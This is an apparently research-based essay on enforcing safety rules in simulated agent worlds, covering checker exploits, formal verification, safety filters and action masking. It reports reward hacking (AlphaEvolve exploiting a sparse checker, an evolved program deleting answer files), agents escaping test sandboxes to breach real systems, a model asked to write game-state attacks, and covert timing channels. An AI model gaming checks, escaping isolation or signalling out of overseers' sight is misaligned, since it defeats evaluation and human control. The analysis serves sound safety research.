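*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, to search for mathematical objects with record-breaking properties. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a checker that tested a condition only at separate points when the condition was supposed to hold everywhere. For example, a checker might test whether a function is non-negative at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function sin(10πx) passes because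 it is 0 at all of these points, although it is negative on half of the interval. Physics engines that check for overlaps only at the end of each step can similarly miss overlaps that occur during the step.

Other faults don't benefit the agent. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models that control simulated robots. In one run, a model put a can into a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

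In such cases, the physics engine, PhysX, typically reported that the can overlapped the basket's wall by about 2 cm, when the parts in question were typically 15 mm apart. The error arose because the engine's distance calculation treated triangles below a fixed threshold as having no area. That threshold works out to about 1.7 cm², and small pieces of a thin wall fall below it. A later version of PhysX uses about 0.06 mm². With a smaller threshold, one model succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before.

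A false alarm is harmless if the program responds by stopping a movement early. PhysX responds by pushing the bodies apart, so the mechanism that prevents overlap did the damage. Zhou and colleagues also placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, without a robot, to compare how engines remove an overlap:

| Engine and setting | Share of cans thrown out of position | Estimated time to remove the overlap |
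|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark's settings | 91% | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, separation at up to 1 m/s | 65% | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation at up to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 38.6 ms |

In PhysX, separating overlapping bodies more gently takes longer. If the bodies were agents, the designer would have to choose between enforcing the rule against co-location quickly and not hurting them.

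Ejected cans occasionally fell back into the basket, but the fault mostly lowered the models' scores, so a learning agent would have had little reason to seek it. A world where agents have found no exploits may still contain faults that harm them.

### Learned and narrated worlds

Zhou and colleagues could trace the flying cans to one number because the engine was written as code. In other simulated worlds, a neural network learns from examples to predict the next state. If solid bodies never overlap in the examples, the network may learn that overlap is very unlikely, but nothing in it makes overlap impossible. Its predictions are also least reliable in situations the examples don't cover, and an agent that benefits from errors will tend to end up in those situations.

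*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 400 works on such systems. It reserves the term "simulator" for a model whose predictions over many steps respect the laws of its domain, whether physical laws or the rules of a computer program. By this standard, a learned world counts as a simulator only if testing shows that it respects those laws.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested one simulator design in detail. He trained control policies for a four-legged robot inside neural-network simulators, then ran the policies in MuJoCo. Every simulator he had trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. Walking policies came only from a simulator that the design's original developers had released and from some lightly altered copies of it.

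Part of the explanation is probably that the learned simulator has no code for falling. Instead, a second network predicts whether an episode has ended in a fall, and the 200 seconds of recordings available to Singh contain no falls. Making the simulator more accurate didn't solve the problem. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained them further on data from his MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

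This evidence covers only one robot trotting on flat ground. Singh built the MuJoCo model himself and used no real robot. The evidence is also about falling, which is different from overlapping. But a network that had to learn the co-location rule from recordings would depend on its examples in the same way.

A designer who wants to pause the world whenever the network's predictions are unreliable needs a way to detect this. In the system Singh studied, five predictors make separate forecasts, and large disagreements between them were a good sign of large errors. However, the range of outcomes implied by their disagreement contained the true outcome only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated range of that kind. Two other checks, including one that compared predicted joint angles with predicted joint speeds, didn't work as alarms during a run.

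In a world narrated by a language model, an agent can also get around the rules by persuading the model, because the same model reads the agents' requests and decides what is physically possible. Suppose a model narrates the corridor world and the story so far is the only record of where everyone is. If A writes, "I squeeze past B," the model may well allow it, even though the corridor is one cell wide, because people squeeze past each other in many stories. A could also argue that B has already left.

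To enforce a hard constraint, such a world must store its state outside the language model and use ordinary code to decide which changes are allowed. The model could translate A's sentence into one of the five moves, the transition function could accept or reject the move, and the model could describe the result. SimWorld, the simulated city by Ren and colleagues, works somewhat like this. Language models choose actions in words, the simulator breaks these down into small movements, and a game engine computes what happens to the bodies. When the program generates a new city, it also rejects any new building that overlaps another.

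The guarantee then covers the stored positions but not the descriptions. If the model generates a description for B in which A has just walked through B, B may act on it even though A never moved. Agents therefore need to receive positions directly from the stored record.

### The host computer

The proof of the co-location rule assumes that only the transition function can change the stored positions. This assumption concerns the computer that runs the simulator, and it can be false if the agents are programs on the same computer.

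Memory protection is the oldest safeguard. The operating system gives each running program a table of the memory it may use, and the processor consults the table whenever the program reads or writes. If the program tries to use any other memory, the processor stops it and hands control to the operating system. An agent that runs as a separate program can't overwrite B's position, as long as the processor and the operating system work correctly. (Researchers have proved this kind of property for some small operating-system kernels, as the next section explains.)

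*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a simulator without this separation. Language models write programs that control agents in a grid game about apples and waste, and the simulator passes each program the live object that stores the game. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to abuse this access, it produced five attacks. Some changed the state of the game, for example by disabling rivals, and others changed how the world produced apples. Because the researchers asked for these attacks, the test doesn't show that the model would cheat without being asked. The attacks bypassed the game's rules, so the rules didn't protect the other agents.

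Another method is to restrict the instructions that an agent's program can contain. WebAssembly, a format that web browsers use to run untrusted code, gives each program its own block of memory and checks that every read and write stays inside that block. The format has no instructions for opening files or using a network. A program can reach the outside only through functions that the host supplies, so a designer could supply only one, which requests a move. This adds the software that runs WebAssembly to the trusted base, the set of things that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

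Separate memory doesn't prevent agents from using up shared resources. Lehman and colleagues describe a tournament between programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by placing its mark extremely far away. Its opponents crashed when they ran out of memory trying to store a board large enough to include the mark. The move was legal, and a limit on coordinates would have prevented the crashes.

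Agents can also communicate through side effects. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to run another person's program on confidential data without the program leaking it. Even a program that can't write files or send messages can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and other programs can detect the resulting change in speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels.

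Suppose the designer of the corridor world has banned messages to prevent lies about food. A can still send B one bit per step by choosing a quick or a slow calculation before each move, if B can measure the delay. At ten steps per second, a sentence of 50 characters takes about 40 seconds. The designer can close this channel by making every step take the same time, but other shared parts of the machine may provide new channels. Such a channel would break a rule of noninterference but not the co-location rule.

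### Five moves or a whole computer

Programs that can send very little are the safest to isolate. Two agents with five moves each have 25 combinations of moves. The corridor world has at most 53,361 states, so there are at most 1,334,025 cases, and a computer can test the transition function on all of them. If an agent may instead submit a program of 20 printable characters, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible programs. That is too many to test, so the designer has to rely on general arguments about the software that runs them.

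Wider access also lets agents tamper with how they are scored. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers. The scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all its competitors.

A network connection widens the interface much further because it adds other computers whose faults the designer can't inspect. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had reached real systems from environments meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

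An invariant of the corridor world wouldn't protect against such a case. A and B could stay in separate cells, with full energy, while the programs controlling them damaged a computer that isn't part of the simulator's state.

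## What formal verification has delivered

A proof on paper may be enough for the short procedure that keeps agents in separate cells, but a whole simulator has too much code for people to check reliably by hand. Engineers with the same problem have used formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof about a program, on operating systems, robots and aircraft. Some of the rules they proved closely resemble the co-location rule.

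### What a machine-checked proof contains

A machine-checked proof about a world has four parts:

- A model, which defines the states, the starting state and the transition function mathematically.
- A property, which is a statement about the model.
- A proof of that statement, which the computer checks step by step against the rules of logic.
- A link, which is evidence that the program people actually run behaves like the model.

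To write the co-location rule formally, let pos(s, i) be the cell of agent i in state s. The property is

Inv(s): for all agents i and j, if i ≠ j, then pos(s, i) ≠ pos(s, j)

If s₀ is the starting state and step is the transition function, the designer has to prove two theorems:

1. Inv(s₀)
2. For every state s and every combination of requests r, if Inv(s), then Inv(step(s, r)).

The prover needs a complete definition of `step`, including what happens when an agent walks into a wall or has no energy. If `step` resolves moves in rounds, the prover also needs an argument that the rounds end.

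The statement itself can be wrong in small ways. According to *The Proof*, a page from the Australian research group Trustworthy Systems, formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Suppose the program gives agents that are waiting to return to the map the position "none". Two such agents have the same position, so Inv is false and can't be proved. The designer can limit the rule to agents on the map, but a transition function that deletes every agent would then satisfy it. Proving that step never removes an agent would close this gap, but the prover can't detect that this second theorem is missing.

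### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker searches every reachable state and needs little human help. It can check the corridor world with two agents, but the result doesn't cover a third agent or a different map.

With a theorem prover, the designer can prove the two theorems for any number of agents and any map. But people usually have to supply the main ideas of the proof, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the statement is false or the proof is just incomplete. It therefore makes sense to run a model checker on a small version of the world first to catch simple mistakes.

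The prover is also a program and could have bugs. Some provers, such as Isabelle, can export proofs that a much smaller program can check independently.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and a proof that the code does only what an abstract specification allows. Because of this relationship, called refinement, most properties proved about the specification also hold for the C code.

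The proof holds for any applications running on the kernel, including faulty and malicious ones, because Klein and colleagues assume that an application might change any memory it is allowed to access and make any request at any time. The designer of a simulated world can make the same assumption about its agents.

The team proved more than 150 invariants. One is that objects in the kernel's memory never overlap, which is like a rule that no two agents can occupy the same place, but for data.

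Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 for general tools and methods. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need 6 person-years of proof work. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but could crash the kernel or make it insecure.

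Changing a verified program can take a lot of work because the proof has to be updated too. The team needed one day to add a request that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to update the proof. But when they added interrupts and new memory features, which took several months to build, the proof took another 1.5 to 2 person-years. New code has to preserve all the existing invariants, and if it introduces new invariants, the existing code has to preserve those as well. The designer of a verified grid world would face the same problem when adding agents that teleport or grow.

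The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a proof that the kernel's binary code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. According to the seL4 project, the proofs for 64-bit Arm processors now cover integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means a program can't change another program's data without authorisation, much like the boundary rule for harm. Confidentiality means a program can't learn anything without authorisation, which is close to noninterference.

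The proofs now have nearly a million lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, but they don't cover every configuration of the kernel. In 2024, 18 of 32 configurations were verified, according to slides from the seL4 project. Version 16, announced in July 2026, added a proof for a configuration that runs on 64-bit RISC-V processors and fixed a fault in cache handling that could crash the kernel on older Arm processors (seL4, 2026). The 2009 proof assumed that cache management was correct, so the fault doesn't contradict it.

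Covert timing channels are still an open problem. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) points out that even reading memory changes the processor's cache state, which memory protection doesn't prevent. This makes such channels possible.

### Robots that may be hit only while at rest

No robot can prevent every collision, because something may run into it while it is parked. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore had to decide which collisions count as the robot's fault. They proved four versions of safety:

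- Static safety: the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- Passive safety: the robot is never in a collision while it is moving, though something may hit it while it is at rest.
- Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop.
- Passive orientation safety: the robot is responsible only for collisions on the sides it can observe, for example not for those from behind.

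For a simple case of passive safety, suppose a robot and an obstacle approach each other head-on. The robot moves at speed v and can brake at rate b, and the obstacle's speed is at most V. The robot needs v/b seconds to stop and travels v²/(2b) in that time, while the obstacle travels up to Vv/b. The robot therefore has to start braking while the gap is still larger than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b

With v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and V = 1 m/s, this comes to 2 m. If the obstacle takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs another metre to stop, so passive friendly safety requires 3 m. The verified controllers also allow for the robot's reaction time, and some allow for limited errors in its sensors and motors. Mitsch and colleagues proved liveness properties too, meaning that the robot can still reach its goals and pass through intersections.

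If every agent in a simulated world is passively safe, no two ever collide, because a collision requires at least one of them to be moving, and a passively safe agent never collides while moving. A designer who controls all the agents can therefore enforce the full co-location rule through passive safety, but this doesn't stop agents from blocking each other's way.

### ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. It tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either, and mostly bases this advice on a huge table of scores that a computer optimised in advance. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

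Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, tested the table with a theorem prover and an exhaustive search. For each type of advice, they wrote a formula for the positions and speeds from which the pilot can follow it without a near collision, and used the prover to show that the formula was correct. A computer then only had to do a short calculation for each of the table's 648.6 billion entries, instead of simulating every possible flight.

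Assuming pilots take three seconds to react, about 97.7% of the entries either gave safe advice or covered situations where no advice was safe. In the other 2.3%, more than 15 billion entries, the table's advice failed the test although other advice would have passed.

In one of these cases, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 50 feet per second. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot acts, the aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off about 155 feet above the starting altitude, and when the aircraft meet 22 seconds after the start, they are only 67 feet apart vertically.

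The proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, the intruder doesn't react, the system has perfect information about positions and speeds, and the pilot keeps following the same advice. In practice, ACAS X can change its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore counts the entries whose advice a later instruction might not be able to correct, although other advice would have been safe. It finds between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how pilots respond.

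Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because the real system also calculates scores for situations between the entries. The developers used the results to improve the system. They had also found one of the problems independently by simulation. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021) relaxes some of the assumptions by treating the encounter as a game between two independent players, which allows the intruder to change course.

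### Proofs with unknown quantities

A shield that has to assume the worst about its world can be very restrictive. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a way to relax a shield as it learns more, without proving everything again. In their main example, a train at position x must stop before point e. It travels at speed v, accelerates at rate A, brakes at rate B and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if

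x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

so that the train can speed up until its next decision and still stop in time. At 10 m/s, with A and B at 1 m/s² and T at one second, it needs 71 m of free track.

If the brakes may be weaker than expected and the shield can assume only 0.5 m/s², the train needs 131.5 m. If measurements then show that the brakes achieve at least 0.9 m/s², it needs only about 78 m. An expert proves the rule once, using a symbol for the guaranteed braking rate, and the program fills in better values as the train runs.

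The measurements are noisy, so any estimate may be wrong. The shield divides a total allowed risk ε among the statistical estimates, which keeps the train safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The agent must choose which measurements to use without seeing their values, so that it can't pick only those that happen to look favourable.

In four case studies, no shielded agent crashed. Unshielded agents reached unsafe states during training and, in all but one environment, afterwards too. As with other shields, the guarantee depends on the model of the environment.

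### Faults in verified systems

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs. Over three years, they used it to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers. They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program specifies. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong results from the verified part of the version then in development.

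They did find errors in a part of CompCert that had no proof at the time. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the rule that a certain number must fit into 16 bits. The compiler could produce a number that was too large, and the proof still held because the model allowed it. In this case the next program in the chain rejected the output.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate data across several computers. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols.

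| Where the fault lay | Known cases | A similar fault in a grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Three of the 16 distributed-system bugs | The rule bans sharing a cell, but the designer also wanted to ban swaps |
| Assumptions about surrounding code or hardware | The 16-bit limit in CompCert, the 11 connection bugs, seL4's cache fault | Restart code places an agent without checking the cell |
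| Code and tools without a proof | CompCert's unverified part, the two tool bugs | A compiler error lets one agent's position overwrite another's |

The last two rows belong to the trusted base. In both studies, the proofs worked well, and the remaining bugs were outside what they covered. Testing should therefore concentrate on the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this purpose that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

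### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar methods for advanced AI systems that act in the real world. The approach needs a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

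Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs would apply only to a model, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough. The most feared harms, such as engineered diseases, depend on human bodies and societies, which are much more complicated than a train. Even a perfect model would need far more precise measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can make.

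One reply to Dickson's objection is that a model can be useful without being exact if it allows for everything that might happen. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, assume only that an obstacle has a maximum speed, without predicting where it will go. They also describe monitors that check whether a real robot still behaves as the model assumes. This works for narrow claims such as "the robot stops in time", where a few measurable limits are enough. But nobody has a similar short list of limits for whether a molecule will cause an epidemic. For broad claims about harm in the physical world, Dickson's objection still seems unanswered to me.

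### When the world is itself a program

Most of Dickson's objection doesn't apply inside a simulated world. The program loads the starting state from a file, so nobody has to measure it, and the transition function describes exactly how the world changes. The designer still has to show that the running code matches the definition in the prover, but the seL4 proofs show this can be done for thousands of lines of code. The agents can be as complicated as people or language models, because the proof covers every request they could make.

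An exact description of a simulated world doesn't guarantee that a proof about it is feasible. If a neural network predicts the world's next state, the designer can read every number in the network but may still be unable to prove that it never lets two bodies overlap.

The objection still applies wherever the simulation connects to the physical world, through the host computer or a network. It also applies to moral harm, which the stored state may not record.

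### AI systems that write proofs

The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for every line of C, and took roughly half a working day per line of code. Few designers of simulated worlds could put in that much work, so it matters how much of it AI systems can take over. They are well suited to it in one respect, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof no matter how convincing it looks.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs that met formal specifications and to prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where proofs need more detail. On an older set of tasks that required only proofs in Dafny, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Newer models would probably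 do better. Most of these tasks are small compared with a kernel, so the results don't show that a model could have produced the seL4 proof.

Work from 2026 applies language models to finding invariants, the task that took most of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof. *CIll*, for example, uses language models to look for the stronger statements that a proof by induction needs. They could also make it easier to repair a proof after each change to the simulated world.

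People still have to decide what to prove. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but a model that has to write its own could make the task easier by weakening the rule or adding a false assumption, and a checker would accept the resulting proof. The designer therefore has to read the definitions, the theorems and the list of assumptions, even if nobody reads the proof. The co-location rule takes one line to state, though the definition of `step` is longer.

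## What agents learn where harm cannot happen

A proof about the transition function holds for every possible agent, so it doesn't show what particular agents have learned to prefer. Those preferences matter if anyone later runs the agents in a world without the rule.

Suppose the corridor world has a sixth action, "strike", which would take 5 energy from an agent in a neighbouring cell. The designer bans it by making the transition function treat every strike as a wait. A stands on the food with B beside it. Whether A waits or strikes, A stays at 10 energy and B loses its usual one point. Both actions earn A the same reward, so training gives A no reason to prefer either, and an agent that strikes half the time can still earn the highest possible reward. In a copy of the world without the ban, B would lose an average of 3.5 energy per step next to this agent, instead of 1.

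If A is hungry and far from the food, striking B wastes a step, as does walking into a wall. Training makes both rarer for the same reason. A learns that striking wastes time, but not what a strike would do to B.

### Masked actions

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies agents trained to collect resources in a small strategy game. At each step, an agent picks a cell and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two cells hold units it can command, so most choices are invalid and achieve nothing.

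In one version, invalid choices carried no penalty. On a map of 4 × 4 cells, the agents learned to collect resources and made only about five invalid choices per game. On a map of 24 × 24 cells, they rarely found a resource, and nearly all of their choices were invalid. Random choices are almost always invalid on a map that large, and wasting steps makes no difference to an agent that is earning no reward.

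A mask prevents an agent from choosing invalid actions. The agent's network gives each action a score, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its score. The mask replaces an invalid action's score with a huge negative number, which makes its probability effectively zero. Huang and Ontañón show that training then has no direct effect on the action's original score.

For example, suppose four actions all start with a score of 1 and a mask forbids the third. Training might raise the first score to 3 and lower the second and fourth to 0, while the third stays at 1. If someone then removes the mask, the agent picks the first action 81% of the time, the third 11%, and the other two 4% each. The forbidden action is almost three times as likely as either of the permitted actions that the agent learned to avoid. In a large network, the forbidden action's score can change too,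 because training one score also shifts others.

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents and found that they made many invalid choices:

| Map | Reward with the mask | Reward without it | Invalid unit choices per game without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 151 |

Games lasted at most 200 steps, so on the largest map the agents chose a valid unit about a quarter of the time. A random choice would succeed about once in 290 tries, so some of what they learned carried over. The invalid choices were useless rather than harmful, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would do with actions that hurt someone.

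Agents trained with a small penalty for invalid choices instead of a mask made almost no invalid choices on the three larger maps, but they collected at most one unit of reward on average. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes another problem with training without a mask. When training discourages an action where it is invalid, the change to the network also discourages it in situations the agent hasn't visited, including some where the action is valid. An agent that has learned not to reach for food in empty cells might therefore fail to reach for food when it first finds some.

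### Three ways to train under a filter

When a filter replaces an action, the training program has to decide which action to learn from.

A training method can learn from the action the agent proposed. If A proposes to drive into B and the filter brings A to a safe stop, the training data record that proposing to drive into B turned out well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying problem action aliasing. Projection onto the nearest safe action maps many proposals to the same safe action. Most of these training methods use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. An accurate critic gives all of those proposals the same value, so it can't guide the agent from a very dangerous proposal towards a slightly dangerous one. A less accurate critic may hide the problem.

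Learning from the executed action avoids crediting the agent's dangerous proposals with results that the filter produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends that the critic learn from executed actions, but the data then contain only safe behaviour. Aliasing also returns in another form if the program trains the agent by calculating how its proposals affect the filter's output, because small changes to a dangerous proposal may not alter that output. Markgraf and colleagues found that training this way sometimes failed to converge.

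The third option is a penalty for being overruled, commonly

w × |proposed action − executed action|²

where w is a weight. If A asks for 1 m/s and the filter allows 0.4 m/s, the penalty is 0.36w, but a request for 0.5 m/s costs only 0.01w. Milder violations now score better than severe ones, so the agent has something to learn from. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, penalties often improved performance, but large weights made it much worse on one balancing task, and in a navigation task penalties slightly reduced the performance of one algorithm.

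### Taking the filter away

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. Some agents trained with a barrier filter, some received a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, and some had both or neither. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test worlds in which each type of agent succeeded.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
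|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Agents trained with only a filter did worse without it than agents that had never had one, apparently because they had come to rely on it. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty during training raised success without a filter by less than one percentage point, though the gain was larger with random disturbances, from 87.6% to 91.7%. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which is useful when training a real robot.

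Results were much worse with several agents. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a central filter corrected their actions. They then removed the filter and counted the episodes with a collision. They also ran most of the policies, without retraining, on 16 robots in an arena with two obstacles.

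| What the agents learned from | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 98.3% | 100% |
| Proposed actions, with a penalty | 44.0% | not reported |
| Executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Executed actions and the filter's answers in near-collisions | 0% | 7.0% |
| The filter's answers alone | 0% | 2.0% |

The robots that learned from proposed actions all reached their goals, so their reward during training would have looked excellent. Only 11% reached their goals with the penalty method, which is adapted from Yang and colleagues' approach. Gadipudi and colleagues tested it as a rival to their own method, so it might do better with more tuning.

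Learning from executed actions worked fairly well until the arena became crowded. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to escape from one. Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, used the filter to compute what each robot should do, and trained the robots to imitate those actions, a form of distillation. The robots learned about near-collisions without colliding, even in the simulator.

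For robots that set their velocities directly, they also prove a limit on how far such a policy can let the gap between two bodies fall below the allowed minimum. If the policy never exceeds the permitted closing speed by more than ν, the gap never falls more than ν/γ below that minimum. Here the barrier function measures the gap as a distance, and γ is the constant in the barrier condition described earlier. With ν = 0.1 m/s and γ = 2 per second, a margin of 5 cm is enough. But the robots must keep the excess speed small in every situation they reach, and training can only make that likely. A separate bound on the probability of a collision assumes that the training situations cover the ones the robots later meet.

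The bound is weaker for robots with limited acceleration, including those in the table, so Gadipudi and colleagues measured the safety of these robots by experiment. They also flew three to five small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot with a filter and a penalty and then removes both, states that the filter's ideal guarantee doesn't carry over to the unfiltered policy.

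### Keeping the filter

The simplest way to avoid these failures is to leave the filter on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends training with the filter because the agent then learns on the same system that people will evaluate and use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train with no information about the filter and still approach the best performance that safety allows. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation, restricts the agent as little as possible, and stays in place after training.

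*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to play against opponents, also calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its agents experience the consequences of being overruled and learn tactics that the filter doesn't need to overrule. This is sensible for a robot whose manufacturer controls its software, but it helps less with harm in general, because there may be no filter that can recognise harm outside the simulator.

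### Protecting, testing and training agents

Whether it matters what A has learned depends on why the designer banned harm. If the purpose is to protect the inhabitants, the ban on strikes achieves this even if A never stops trying to strike.

If the purpose of a simulation is to test the agents, a ban on harm removes much of the evidence. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposes testing AI designs in "simboxes", closed simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are in a simulation. Developers would observe how the agents treat each other and look for designs that produce altruism. This test requires agents that can hurt each other, because an agent that cannot do harm doesn't show altruism by refraining from it.

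A designer can still record attempts, as POGEMA does with collisions. But if A has learned that strikes don't work, neither striking nor holding back is good evidence of whether A is hostile or well-meaning. Attempts made before A discovers the ban are more informative. The designer could also let A strike a character that only appears to be hurt, though this tests A's real inclinations only if A believes the harm is real.

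The designer could also save the world's state, allow the strike, record it and then restore the saved state. No later state would contain damage from the strike, but if B can suffer, it may already have suffered before the restoration.

If agents are being trained for use elsewhere, the ban prevents damage while they learn, but the designer has to add another way for them to learn about harm. Penalties and distillation can provide one if a program can recognise the forbidden act, as it can with collisions and strikes. They can't teach A to avoid a harm that the filter misses, such as blocking the corridor.

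### Making good conduct useful

*Making alignment a law of the universe*, a 2025 blog post, proposes shaping an AI system's environment so that good conduct helps the system achieve its goals, whatever they are. The idea is that people learn about gravity because the knowledge is useful almost everywhere, and kindness to humans could be useful to an AI in the same way.

This differs from a ban on strikes, under which striking is useless but leaves A no worse off than waiting would. Under the post's approach, strikes would remain possible in the corridor world, but other agents would stop sharing food with anyone who used them. A would then have a reason not to strike, but only as long as it needed the others. The post acknowledges a similar problem with AI systems that greatly outmatch people.

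A language model's training environment is mostly text. The post describes a hypothetical model trained on a large body of text in which machines can reverse gravity. Later training could teach the model not to use such machines, but it would only suppress the idea, and the model might return to it when confused or under stress. The post suggests that scheming and deception, which are common in human writing, persist in the same way. It therefore proposes rewriting the original training text according to a set of principles, then comparing a model trained on the new text with one trained on the old. It reports no results from this experiment.

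One commenter doubted that permanently aligning an agent's environment would be easier than aligning the agent, and asked whether an initial environment's influence could last. The author agreed that it would be no easier, because perfectly aligning one amounts to perfectly aligning the other. The commenter thought a good start might still help an agent avoid catastrophic behaviour in the short term.

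### Moving to a world with other laws

Agents may not keep the habits they formed under one set of laws when those laws change. The collision results support this concern. Without their filter, robots rarely collided in groups of three but collided in every episode in a group of 16. Distillation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. An agent that can tell which world it is in poses a harder problem, because it could behave well only where bad behaviour has no effect or is punished.

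One reply is to vary the training worlds so that the agent can't depend on the details of any one of them. Yang and colleagues' agents, which had a filter and a penalty, lost only one percentage point when their movements were randomly disturbed. But that is a small change compared with moving to a world where strikes start to work.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommend exploring dangerous behaviour in simulation as far as possible, because mistakes there do less damage. They expect that agents will still need to do some exploring in the real world, because simulators leave things out. They suggest that an agent could learn about danger in simulation and then act more cautiously outside it.

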